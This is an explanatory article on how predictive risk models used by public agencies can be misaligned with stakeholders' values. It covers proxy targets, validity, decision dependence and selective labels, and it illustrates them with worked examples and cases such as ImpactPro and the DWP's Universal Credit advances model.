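# Value misalignment between predictive models and the people they affect, and how to detect it before deployment

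## Predictive risk models and what counts as misalignment

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that scores each person or case on the chance of some future or hidden outcome. Public agencies use these scores to decide whom to investigate, help or detain. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) lists tax audits, child-abuse hotlines, early-warning systems in schools and the profiling of job seekers among the uses. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) adds homelessness services in North America, which increasingly rank clients for housing by predicted vulnerability. Most of these agencies have more cases than they have the staff, beds or money to handle, and they use the scores to help decide who comes first.

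Value misalignment is a conflict between what a model's target, design or use promotes and what its stakeholders value. The stakeholders are the people the model scores and their families, the frontline workers who read the scores, the agency, the developers and the wider public. A model may suit some of them and harm others. It may also predict its outcome accurately and still work against the agency that paid for it, so misalignment should be treated separately from inaccuracy.

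### How an agency makes and uses a risk model

A hypothetical city office pays a rent supplement. It receives 10,000 applications a year, and its investigators have time to look closely at 1,000 of them before the office pays. Until now they have chosen which ones by hunch. The office hires developers to build a model.

The developers turn each past application into a row of data with inputs and a target. The inputs are facts that the office had on the day the application arrived, such as household size, stated income, type of job contract and missing documents. The target is the recorded outcome that the developers train the model to predict, in this case whether the office recorded an overpayment within a year. A fitting procedure finds the weighting of the inputs that best reproduces the target across the past cases. The model uses those weights to give each new application a score between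 0 and 100%. The office ranks the year's applications by score and flags the top 1,000. The lowest score among them is about 13%, which is the cut-off. The action that follows a flag is that an investigator asks for bank statements, and the applicant waits six weeks for a first payment.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, contrasts this procedure with the older way of making such rules, in which officials argue about which facts should count and how much. With a model, they argue mostly about the target, and the weights are derived from data. The chapter grants that an explicit target has the advantage of leaving less doubt about what officials want. It cites Johnson and Zhang's study of housing assistance, in which housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their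 reasons. The drawback is that everything the officials care about has to fit into one column of data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that the choice of target is often a policy choice, which developers should not make alone.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 applications would lead to an overpayment, a base rate of 5%. The model flags the applications as follows.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
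|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 700 are false flags and the 200 are missed cases. The false-flag rate is the share of all cases without the outcome that the office flags, which here is 700 out of 9,500, or about 7%. However, 70% of the flagged applicants have done nothing to cause an overpayment. Both figures come from the same table, though an official might quote the first and a tenants' group the second.

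Accuracy is a poor measure here because the model is right in 9,100 cases out of 10,000, or 91%, while a rule that flags nobody would be right in 95%. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a forecast that nobody will ever die in traffic, which is nearly always correct for any one person but useless. Developers therefore tend to report other measures. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen application with an overpayment has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the office's model reaches 0.88. Another measure is calibration, which is how closely scores match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of 100 applications with a score of 20% turn out to have an overpayment.

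A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every score by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, even though the scores are then far too low. The paper also argues that no AUC threshold makes a model useful, and that good results on both measures do not show that a model can aid decisions, because neither measure accounts for the harm each kind of error does. The paper is about medicine, but none of this reasoning is specific to medicine.

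### Validity, value alignment and reliability

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) lists three things that an agency must account for at a minimum.

Validity means that a model closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. Coston and colleagues add that the model must be acceptably accurate where the agency will use it, as well as on the data used to build it. They define value alignment as a fit between the "collective values" of the stakeholders and communities concerned and both the aims and the behaviour of the system. The values most often discussed are fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Reliability is how repeatable, consistent and stable the output stays across different users, occasions and conditions. The rent office's model would be unreliable if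 two clerks entered the same application and got different scores, or if the scores lost their meaning once the city changed its rent rules. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that the three overlap, since a change of policy can damage both validity and value alignment.

They nonetheless put validity first, as a prerequisite for values such as fairness. Suppose the rent office wants to treat two districts alike and finds the same false-flag rate in both, using recorded overpayments. If investigators have seldom looked at claims from the northern district, many overpayments there were never recorded, and the two rates match only in the records. Coston and colleagues cite a real case, in which Kallus and Zhou studied New York City's records of police stops. They showed that error rates could be equal across groups among the residents police had stopped, while large differences remained among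 all residents. An agency that tunes its model for fairness on such data may make it less fair without noticing.

The argument is sound for any check that relies on the agency's own records, but it does not cover every question of value. Validity is relative to what the designer intends, and a tenants' union can object to that intention before anyone has collected data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* asks first whether using such a system is morally justifiable at all, on the ground that debating fair shares inside an unjust institution is at best a waste of time. The two orderings are compatible because objections to the aim do not have to wait for validity, as statistical tests of fairness do. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe validity as a necessary early step, after which an agency still has to weigh broader ethical, institutional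 and practical considerations.

### Four situations that people often confuse

When someone complains that a risk model "does not work", the complaint may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The simplest failure is that the model predicts its target badly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that the health-technology company Epic released in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. The paper also discusses the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those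 data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Testing either tool on fresh local data exposes the fault, even if everyone agrees on what the tool is for.

Now suppose that the rent office's model performs as promised, but the office wants to catch applicants who hide income. Its overpayment records don't separate those applicants from shift workers who reported a change of hours a week late, or from cases where the office's own clerks made arithmetic mistakes. Of the 300 flags that the table counts as correct, perhaps 60 concern hidden income. The AUC is still 0.88 and the calibration is still good, because both compare the scores with recorded overpayments. For the office's purpose, however, 940 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, and many fall on people who stand out only because they have irregular jobs. The model predicts overpayments accurately but is misaligned, including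 with the agency's own purpose. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns more generally that standard evaluations risk approving models that are accurate for a stand-in outcome but invalid for the intended one.

Some difference between the two is normal. Wang and colleagues set out the intended outcome, the target and the decision for eight influential tools, including these four.

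| Tool | Intended outcome | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release before trial, or amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Student dropout | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer a student targeted help |
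| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk care programme |

A better prediction target does not help if people object to the agency's aim. Suppose the rent office pays for a careful review of old files, labels hidden income correctly and gets a model that predicts it well. The office would see nothing to fix, but applicants may still object. They want the right amount, on time, and a search for overpayments does not help a family that has claimed less than it is owed.

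Outsiders can find it hard to tell an unwelcome goal from a badly chosen prediction target. In the standard example, the developers of ImpactPro used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, and the scores underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the programme. People usually describe this as an oversight that a better target would fix. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises another possibility, that the healthcare system wanted to reduce costs regardless of whose health suffered. In that case the target suited the goal, and the problem was the goal itself. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which account is right, so someone has to find out what the managers wanted. Sometimes the managers have not decided. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that employment offices prioritise job seekers at high risk of long-term unemployment either because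 they believe early help works best for them or because they think these people deserve more help, and that the two reasons call for different models.

The remaining possibility is that the stakeholders disagree among themselves. Rent office applicants with a steady salary rarely get a flag and may be glad of a system that pays them sooner, while shift workers face most of the delays. Moon and Guha use a simple model to show that ranking people for scarce resources creates such conflicts even when the scores are faultless. Suppose the office also has 100 places on a debt-counselling scheme and offers them in order of need to groups of 60, 80 and 100 people. Everyone in the first group gets a place, members of the second group each have a 50% chance of getting one of the remaining 40, and the third group gets nothing. Each further person who joins the first group lowers the chances of everyone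 in the second by 1/80. If the office instead reserves a fixed portion of the places for each group, nobody's chances depend on the size of another group, but some of the neediest people go without. Moon and Guha assume that members of the same group always have equal chances, so discrimination within groups does not contribute to the result.

### Whose values are the collective values?

This disagreement is a problem for the definition of value alignment in Coston and colleagues, which refers to the "collective values" of stakeholders. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that if these are the values everybody shares, there are almost none. People's preferences overlap less as the group grows, leaving only a few words such as "justice" or "welfare" that are too coarse to build anything from. Everyone around the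 rent office favours fairness, but the city treasurer may take it to mean that nobody receives more than the rules allow, while a shift worker may take it to mean that nobody waits longer for having an irregular job.

Averaging is the obvious alternative. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) has a formal version, in which a number between −1 and 1 expresses how strongly a person *a* prefers one state of the world, *s*, to another, *s′*, in the light of some value. The preference of the whole group *G* is the mean:

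$$R_G(s,s') = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{a \in G} R_a(s,s')$$

For example, 1,000 applicants might compare the city with the screening model to the city without it. If 900 mildly like the quicker decisions, at 0.2 each, and 100 shift workers reject the model as strongly as the scale allows, at −1 each, the mean is (180 − 100)/1,000, or 0.08, so the group as a whole slightly prefers the model. The same arithmetic applies across values, so an applicant's gain in speed can offset a loss of privacy.

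*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this kind of aggregation for overlooking how contested and plural people's values are, and recommends looking for norms that the parties could agree on for a particular system. At the rent office, that might be a limit on how long a flag may delay a payment. But Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, warn that stakeholders may not accept the same controlling value, and they found far less research on managing compromise than on adding up preferences. It seems safer to check separately for each group whether the model serves what that group values, and to report the results side by side.

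### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix's own account is designed to give that kind of answer. It borrows from economics the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The AI system is the agent. The principals are the people it acts for, and LaCroix includes both those who build, run, regulate or use the system and those it affects. Counting affected people as principals is questionable in some settings, since an applicant for a rent supplement has not delegated anything to a model. It is easier to defend for public agencies, which act in the name of the citizens they score.

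Misalignment can then arise along three axes. On the objectives axis, the formal objective differs from the true one, as when the office wants to find hidden income but predicts overpayments. On the information axis, the principals cannot see or verify what the system does. LaCroix includes here both opaque models and conditions of use that differ from the training data, so the sepsis tool's unnoticed weakness largely belongs on this axis. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, and covers conflicts between the agency and applicants as well as conflicts among applicants.

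Information should be a separate axis because a model with a good target and an acceptable aim can still treat people unfairly if they cannot correct it. Wang and colleagues describe a model that the Netherlands deployed in 2013 to detect welfare fraud, which led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse.

Progress on one axis can make another worse. For example, bringing more groups into the discussion makes the objective harder to specify. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always partial and relative to some principal, so we can't say whether a model is aligned without specifying for whom. One reply is that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure for choosing the objective. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over authority, but points out that a fairly chosen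 target may still be a poor stand-in, that outsiders may still be unable to inspect the model, and that those with more expertise and power will shape the procedure.

LaCroix also argues that, for sufficiently complex aims, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. Measuring the gap between a target and the true objective requires the true objective in measurable form, and anyone who had that would have used it as the target. LaCroix may well be right about a complete score of alignment, but an auditor can find a particular fault without measuring the true objective. The method in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* needs only observable stand-in outcomes, not the intended one. Similarly, the rent office cannot measure hidden income across 10,000 applications, but it can pull 100 flagged files and count how many contain nothing worse than a late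 payslip.

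## Recorded outcomes that stand in for what the agency wants to know

The rent office would have to pull files by hand because its records have no column for hidden income. Most agencies also lack a column for what they want to know. A child-protection agency wants to know which children are suffering harm, but it has a list of reports and removals. A hospital wants to know who is ill, but it has bills and diagnosis codes. Fitting a model requires a target value for every past case, so the developers use a column that has already been filled in. That column is a proxy, a recorded outcome used as the target in place of the intended outcome.

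Once the office calls the output a "fraud score", few of the people who read it will remember that the developers trained the model on overpayments. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the way data scientists measure things with the traditional approach in social science. A researcher who wants to measure ability in mathematics first defines it, then writes a test, then collects scores. Data scientists mostly start with data that somebody collected for another purpose, and sometimes those data are the organisation's own past decisions. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston gives the example of St George's Medical School, which withdrew an admissions algorithm because it had learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

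### Evidence that a proxy is a good one

Coston and colleagues take their idea of validity from the social sciences, where the fit between a measure and the concept it is meant to capture is called construct validity. Social scientists gather evidence for it in several ways.

Face validity, the weakest kind, means only that the measure looks right. An online shop might judge customers' satisfaction by the share of comments that are positive, which seems reasonable on its face. Coston and colleagues advise using face validity only to rule measures out, since a measure that looks wrong probably is, but a bad measure can also look right. Healthcare cost looks right as a measure of illness because sick people need more care and care costs money.

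Convergent validity means that two measures of the same concept, taken at the same time, agree. The rent office could compare its recorded overpayments with tax data on the same applicants. But the second measure may have the same weakness as the first. Tax data also miss cash wages, so agreement would not be evidence that the office is finding people who work for cash.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track something it should be distinct from. Psychologists have struggled to show this for tests of social intelligence, because the scores correlate highly with measures of mental alertness. Patients would get the wrong treatment if a depression questionnaire mostly detected anxiety. For the rent office, the risk is that the score picks out irregular working hours at least as well as overpayments. Coston has turned this requirement into a statistical test.

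A measure has predictive validity if it predicts a related outcome later. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's developers used this kind of validity to defend foster placement as a proxy for harm. They linked the tool's scores to later hospital visits for injuries.

All this evidence usually comes from the population as a whole. A proxy can track the intended outcome well on average but much better in one group than in another, and then the model will treat the two groups differently for no good reason.

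### A perfect model of the records

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 families live in the east and 1,000 in the west. In each district, 100 families have a child who is suffering harm. Teachers and police in the east report more of what they see, so 60 of the cases there reach the agency's records, compared with 30 in the west. For simplicity, every recorded case in this example is genuine.

| | East | West |
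|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with real harm | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 30 |
| Average score of a calibrated model | 6% | 3% |
| Harmed families with no record | 40 | 70 |

A model that is perfectly calibrated to the records gives the eastern families an average score of 6% and the western families 3%. It therefore rates the east as twice as risky, although the true rate is 10% in both. The recorded rate in a district is the product of two things:

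$$\text{recorded rate} = \text{rate of real harm} \times \text{share of harmed families on record}$$

The recorded rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 in the east and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 in the west. But the west would also have a recorded rate of 0.03 if only 50 of its families had a harmed child and 60% of them were on record. In that case the east really would be twice as risky and the model would be right. The 2,000 rows of data fit both explanations, so the agency can't tell from them alone which is true. It needs evidence from outside the records, such as a survey or a careful review of randomly chosen families.

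A better model doesn't help either. Suppose the developers find inputs that let the model identify every recorded case without error. The AUC is now 1 and there are no false flags in either district, but the model still misses 40 harmed families in the east and 70 in the west.

The same proxy can work against different people in two programmes, depending on what the agency does with a flag. If a flag leads to a visit from a support worker, harmed families in the west go without help more often. If it leads to an unwelcome investigation, families in the east are investigated more often than a fair count of harm would justify.

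### Healthcare costs in place of illness

The founding study of this problem, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined ImpactPro, the cost-predicting tool from the previous section. ImpactPro flags patients for a care-management programme that provides extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

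The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with illness as well as spending. Judged by spending, the model looked fair, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. As in the example of the two districts, the record is misleading; here the record is spending, and Black patients are in the position of the western families.

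To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result depends on using the number of chronic conditions to measure need. That number is also a proxy, because a condition appears in a record only after a doctor diagnoses it. This would tend to hide illness among people with poor access to doctors, so the count probably understates the gap.

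Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of inputs. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores in the total-cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying patients with high spending. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the total-cost model, which seems a small loss for a hospital that wants to find ill people.

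The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, the Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The developer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. It did this without adding race to the model or setting separate cut-offs.

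New York State's health and financial regulators responded quickly, writing to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, in October 2019 to tell it to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring federally funded healthcare providers to look for discrimination in their decision-support tools. This duty covers tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, but the bias in this case came from the target, so the rule fits it poorly. Researchers have more usefully focused on the target. Coston's statistical test is partly a response to the study, and Guerdan and colleagues use the choice between cost and healthcare need as their main illustration of how a target can go wrong.

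### Arrests in place of offences

The tools criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend usually learn from re-arrests, because no court has a record of every offence. Someone who commits an undetected crime is therefore counted as not reoffending, and someone the police arrest by mistake is counted as reoffending. Coston and colleagues cite a large body of research that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that Black and White people commit at similar rates. A model may thus predict re-arrest accurately but crime quite inaccurately. Fogliato and colleagues, whose 2021 work Coston cites in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, question the proxy because its validity differs by race.

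In the pretrial setting that Coston and colleagues describe, judges consider how likely a defendant is to be arrested for a new crime before trial, so arrest can be defended as a target. But the usual reason for detaining someone is the danger they pose to other people, and an arrest for a minor offence in a heavily policed district is weak evidence of danger. Developers can narrow the target to arrests for violent offences, which depend less on police discretion, but this leaves far fewer cases to learn from. They cannot do what Obermeyer and colleagues did, because no equivalent of the medical record shows which defendants offended without being caught.

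### Refused payments in place of fraud

Fraud is also difficult to record because it depends on intent. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. A model scores these requests, and those it rates as high risk go to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

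Accounts of this model's target differ. Coston writes that DWP used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which would count honest mistakes as fraud. In its public entry for the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent and the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". It withholds most other technical details. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that DWP trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals and that the model flags possible fraud and error.

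Coston's description more closely matches a separate DWP model, which selects Housing Benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), DWP justified the national launch with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. That figure covers every kind of error. In three years of use, the model wrongly flagged about 200,000 people, and the department spent about £4.4 million checking them. So even by that broad measure, the model did much worse in use than the pilot had suggested.

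Better data exist for the advances model. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that a first internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that DWP redacted the details showing which groups the model treated worse. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives fuller results from a fairness assessment of requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to an employee and how often those referrals were "correct". A value of 1 means the group fared the same as its comparison group.

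| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

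The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct little more than half as often, so that group's rate of mistaken referrals was more than 2.8 times as high. The referral ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain the model. It still saw "minimal concerns" about discrimination, because an employee always makes the decision and legitimate claimants whom the model referred typically waited only one day longer.

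DWP's reading of these figures is questionable. It counts a result as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1, so couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and couples' referrals were correct only about a quarter as often as single people's, a worse record than that of the 55–65 group. By contrast, DWP marked the result for non-UK nationals as a reason for retraining, although their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals.

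All of these figures also depend on DWP counting a referral as correct if the employee refused the payment. An employee might refuse an advance because the claimant could not produce a document in time, and the refusal would then appear in the statistics as fraud. Employees don't know which requests the model referred, and they also review some that it rated as low risk. These precautions guard against employees simply agreeing with the model, but they can't show whether a refusal means fraud.

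Evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, and DWP has little. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. It infers the level from wider statistics and puts the loss for 2024–25 between zero and £60 million. Schofield also wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

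The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA explains that it was satisfied, from classified information DWP provided, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is limited reassurance, because the hospital model was racially biased even though it did not use race. The similar rates of correct referrals are better evidence in DWP's favour, provided that staff refuse UK and non-UK nationals on equally good grounds.

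DWP has since moved towards using AI on a wider range of claims. In a written parliamentary exchange published on 22 October, *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals proved right, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, gave no figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Claimants can learn very little from her answer, though it is consistent with the advances model if a check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation.

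Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that selects existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. DWP said staff would make all decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Greenwood had described these reviews as accuracy checks on claims at risk of being incorrect. If the reviews are only meant to check accuracy, any inaccuracy is a reasonable target for the model. It becomes a poor proxy as soon as officials or the public treat a high score as a sign of dishonesty. Greenwood's answer could encourage that reading, since it lists the reviews among the department's measures to tackle fraud.

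### How developers settle on a target

Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers can choose poor proxies even when they think about validity. In late 2023, the researchers interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. The participants first described how they had chosen a target in a past project. They then worked through an invented case, such as predicting which patients would have high "medical acuity", and chose among several recorded outcomes before and after seeing how well a model could predict each one.

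The participants weighed five criteria for a target: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources it would require, and portability, which is how easily its definition carries over to another place or institution. They usually considered validity without using the formal vocabulary. When a target fell short, they adjusted it, combined it with others or replaced it, and sometimes they gave up the project.

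Participants treated validity as more flexible than their other criteria. One required an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project, but nobody seems to have had an equivalent minimum for validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because a single number can summarise predictive performance, while validity has to be judged from several kinds of evidence. Teams are therefore likely to give performance more weight when they discuss a project. The 0.7 minimum is also arbitrary because, as noted earlier, no AUC threshold makes a model useful.

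Convenience had the same effect. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool considered predicting several outcomes at once to improve validity, but dropped the idea because the code became unreliable. Another participant gave up a model with several outcomes because it was too hard to explain. Someone working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. Copying other teams' choices can cause problems that only users notice. The essay-scoring team used its field's standard measure of accuracy, and the model that did best on it never awarded the top mark. Some pupils rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get that mark.

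Some of these compromises are sensible. A developer of a mathematics tutoring platform chose an imperfect workaround over giving pupils more tests, because tests take time away from lessons. The developer said that a high-stakes use such as university admissions might call for stricter standards. The study is small, its participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and none of them was describing a welfare office or a court. It cannot show how often public agencies make the same compromises, although they too have to work with the records they hold.

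The rent office could easily make this mistake. Suppose its developers label hidden income in a few hundred reviewed files, train a model on those labels and get an AUC of 0.66. The overpayment model has an AUC of 0.88, so if they required at least 0.7, they would drop the new model and keep the old one. But the first AUC measures how well a model predicts hidden income, and the second measures how well a model predicts overpayments. To compare the models fairly, the developers would have each one flag 1,000 applications and count the applicants with hidden income. If the new model finds 90 and the overpayment model finds 60, the office should prefer the new one.

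## Outcomes shaped by earlier decisions

An agency can choose the right outcome to predict and still draw the wrong conclusions from its records, because its earlier decisions affected the outcomes recorded there. This effect is called decision dependence. For example, if a support worker visited a family every week last year and the children are fine, the visits may be the reason, but in the data the family looks like one that never needed visiting.

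### The recorded risk and the risk without help

A hypothetical child-protection agency has files on 100 families that schools reported, and the families all look alike in the files. The agency investigated and helped 80 of them, and 10% of those (8 families) later came to harm. It left the other 20 alone, and 40% of those (also 8 families) came to harm. A model that learns from all 100 files gives such a family a score of 16%. But an agency deciding whether to investigate wants to know the risk if it does nothing, which is 40% if the 80 and the 20 were otherwise alike.

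| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The facts the agency has when it decides | Everything in the file at the time of the report |
| T | The past decision: 1 if the agency intervened, 0 if not | 1 for 80 families, 0 for 20 |
| Y | The recorded outcome: 1 for harm, 0 for none | 1 for 16 families |
| Y(0) | The outcome the family would have without intervention | Known only for the 20 |
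| Y(1) | The outcome the family would have with intervention | Known only for the 80 |

E[Y | X] is the average of Y among cases with the same facts X, which for an outcome of 0 or 1 is simply the share that came to harm. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], but its records give it E[Y | X]:

$$E[Y \mid X] = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.16 \qquad E[Y(0) \mid X] = 0.40$$

The difference matters when the agency can't investigate every family. Suppose it also has files on 100 families that neighbours reported. It investigated none of them, and 20 came to harm. The model scores these families at 20% and the school-reported ones at 16%, so the agency moves its 80 investigations to the neighbour-reported families. If help again prevents three-quarters of the harm, the results are as follows.

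| | School-reported families harmed | Neighbour-reported families harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| After the model | 40 | 8 | 48 |

The model passed over the families that help had been protecting, and 12 more families came to harm. Its scores were perfectly calibrated to the records, so the usual checks would not have detected the problem. If the developers retrained it on the new records, its scores would direct investigators back to the school-reported families.

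Models can also overestimate risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites Koepke and Robinson's phrase "zombie predictions" for the overestimates that court tools make when their data predate reforms, such as new services that help defendants stay out of trouble before trial. Liu and colleagues find that models of E[Y | X], which don't account for past decisions, are more common in practice than models that do.

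### Evidence from a child-welfare hotline

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that staff had decided not to investigate. Both were research models, separate from the county's own tool, and predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months.

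The model trained on all calls matched the recorded outcomes better, and the other model seemed to exaggerate the risk. We would expect this even if the other model were right, because the records include families whose risk the county had already lowered. The researchers then estimated how well each model predicted the outcomes that would have followed if staff had investigated nobody. On that measure the other model did better, and the model trained on all calls underestimated the risk.

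Nobody can observe those outcomes directly, so the researchers looked for other evidence. They simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both Y(0) and Y(1), and the wrong model again scored better on the usual evaluation. They also compared the hotline scores with social workers' later decisions. If social workers judge risk competently, the children they placed outside the home should have had the highest scores. But the model trained on all calls gave more high scores to calls that staff had not investigated. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, this model would catch just over half of the cases that ended in placement, and the other model would catch 73%. Their AUCs for predicting placement were 0.48 and 0.62, respectively.

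An AUC of 0.62 is modest. The agency itself decides on placement, so this comparison measures agreement with social workers more than harm. But an AUC of 0.48 is worse than guessing, which is hard to defend in a tool meant to find children in danger.

Fairness checks can also mislead when earlier decisions have affected the outcomes they use. Coston, Mishler and colleagues describe a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. Suppose that 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, that 20 of those boys get one, and that a model correctly flags all 60 of these pupils. The model flagged 20 of the 90 boys who pass, a false-flag rate of 22%, compared with zero for girls. An auditor using the exam results would conclude that the model is unfair to boys, although it was right about every pupil. The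 researchers found that adjusting a model to correct such figures can increase the disparity in risk without help.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the examples so far, every case has a recorded outcome, but for some cases that outcome followed a different decision from the one the agency is considering. Selective labels are a separate problem, in which the outcome is observed only for cases that received one particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named the problem, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if a judge releases them. Similarly, banks never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

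The same agency can face both problems, depending on which outcome it predicts. Coston and colleagues point out that a child-protection agency can see whether someone reports a family again, regardless of whether it investigated the first report. It sees removals from home only among families it did investigate. Decision dependence is therefore the problem for a model that predicts repeat reports, while selective labels are the problem for one that predicts removals.

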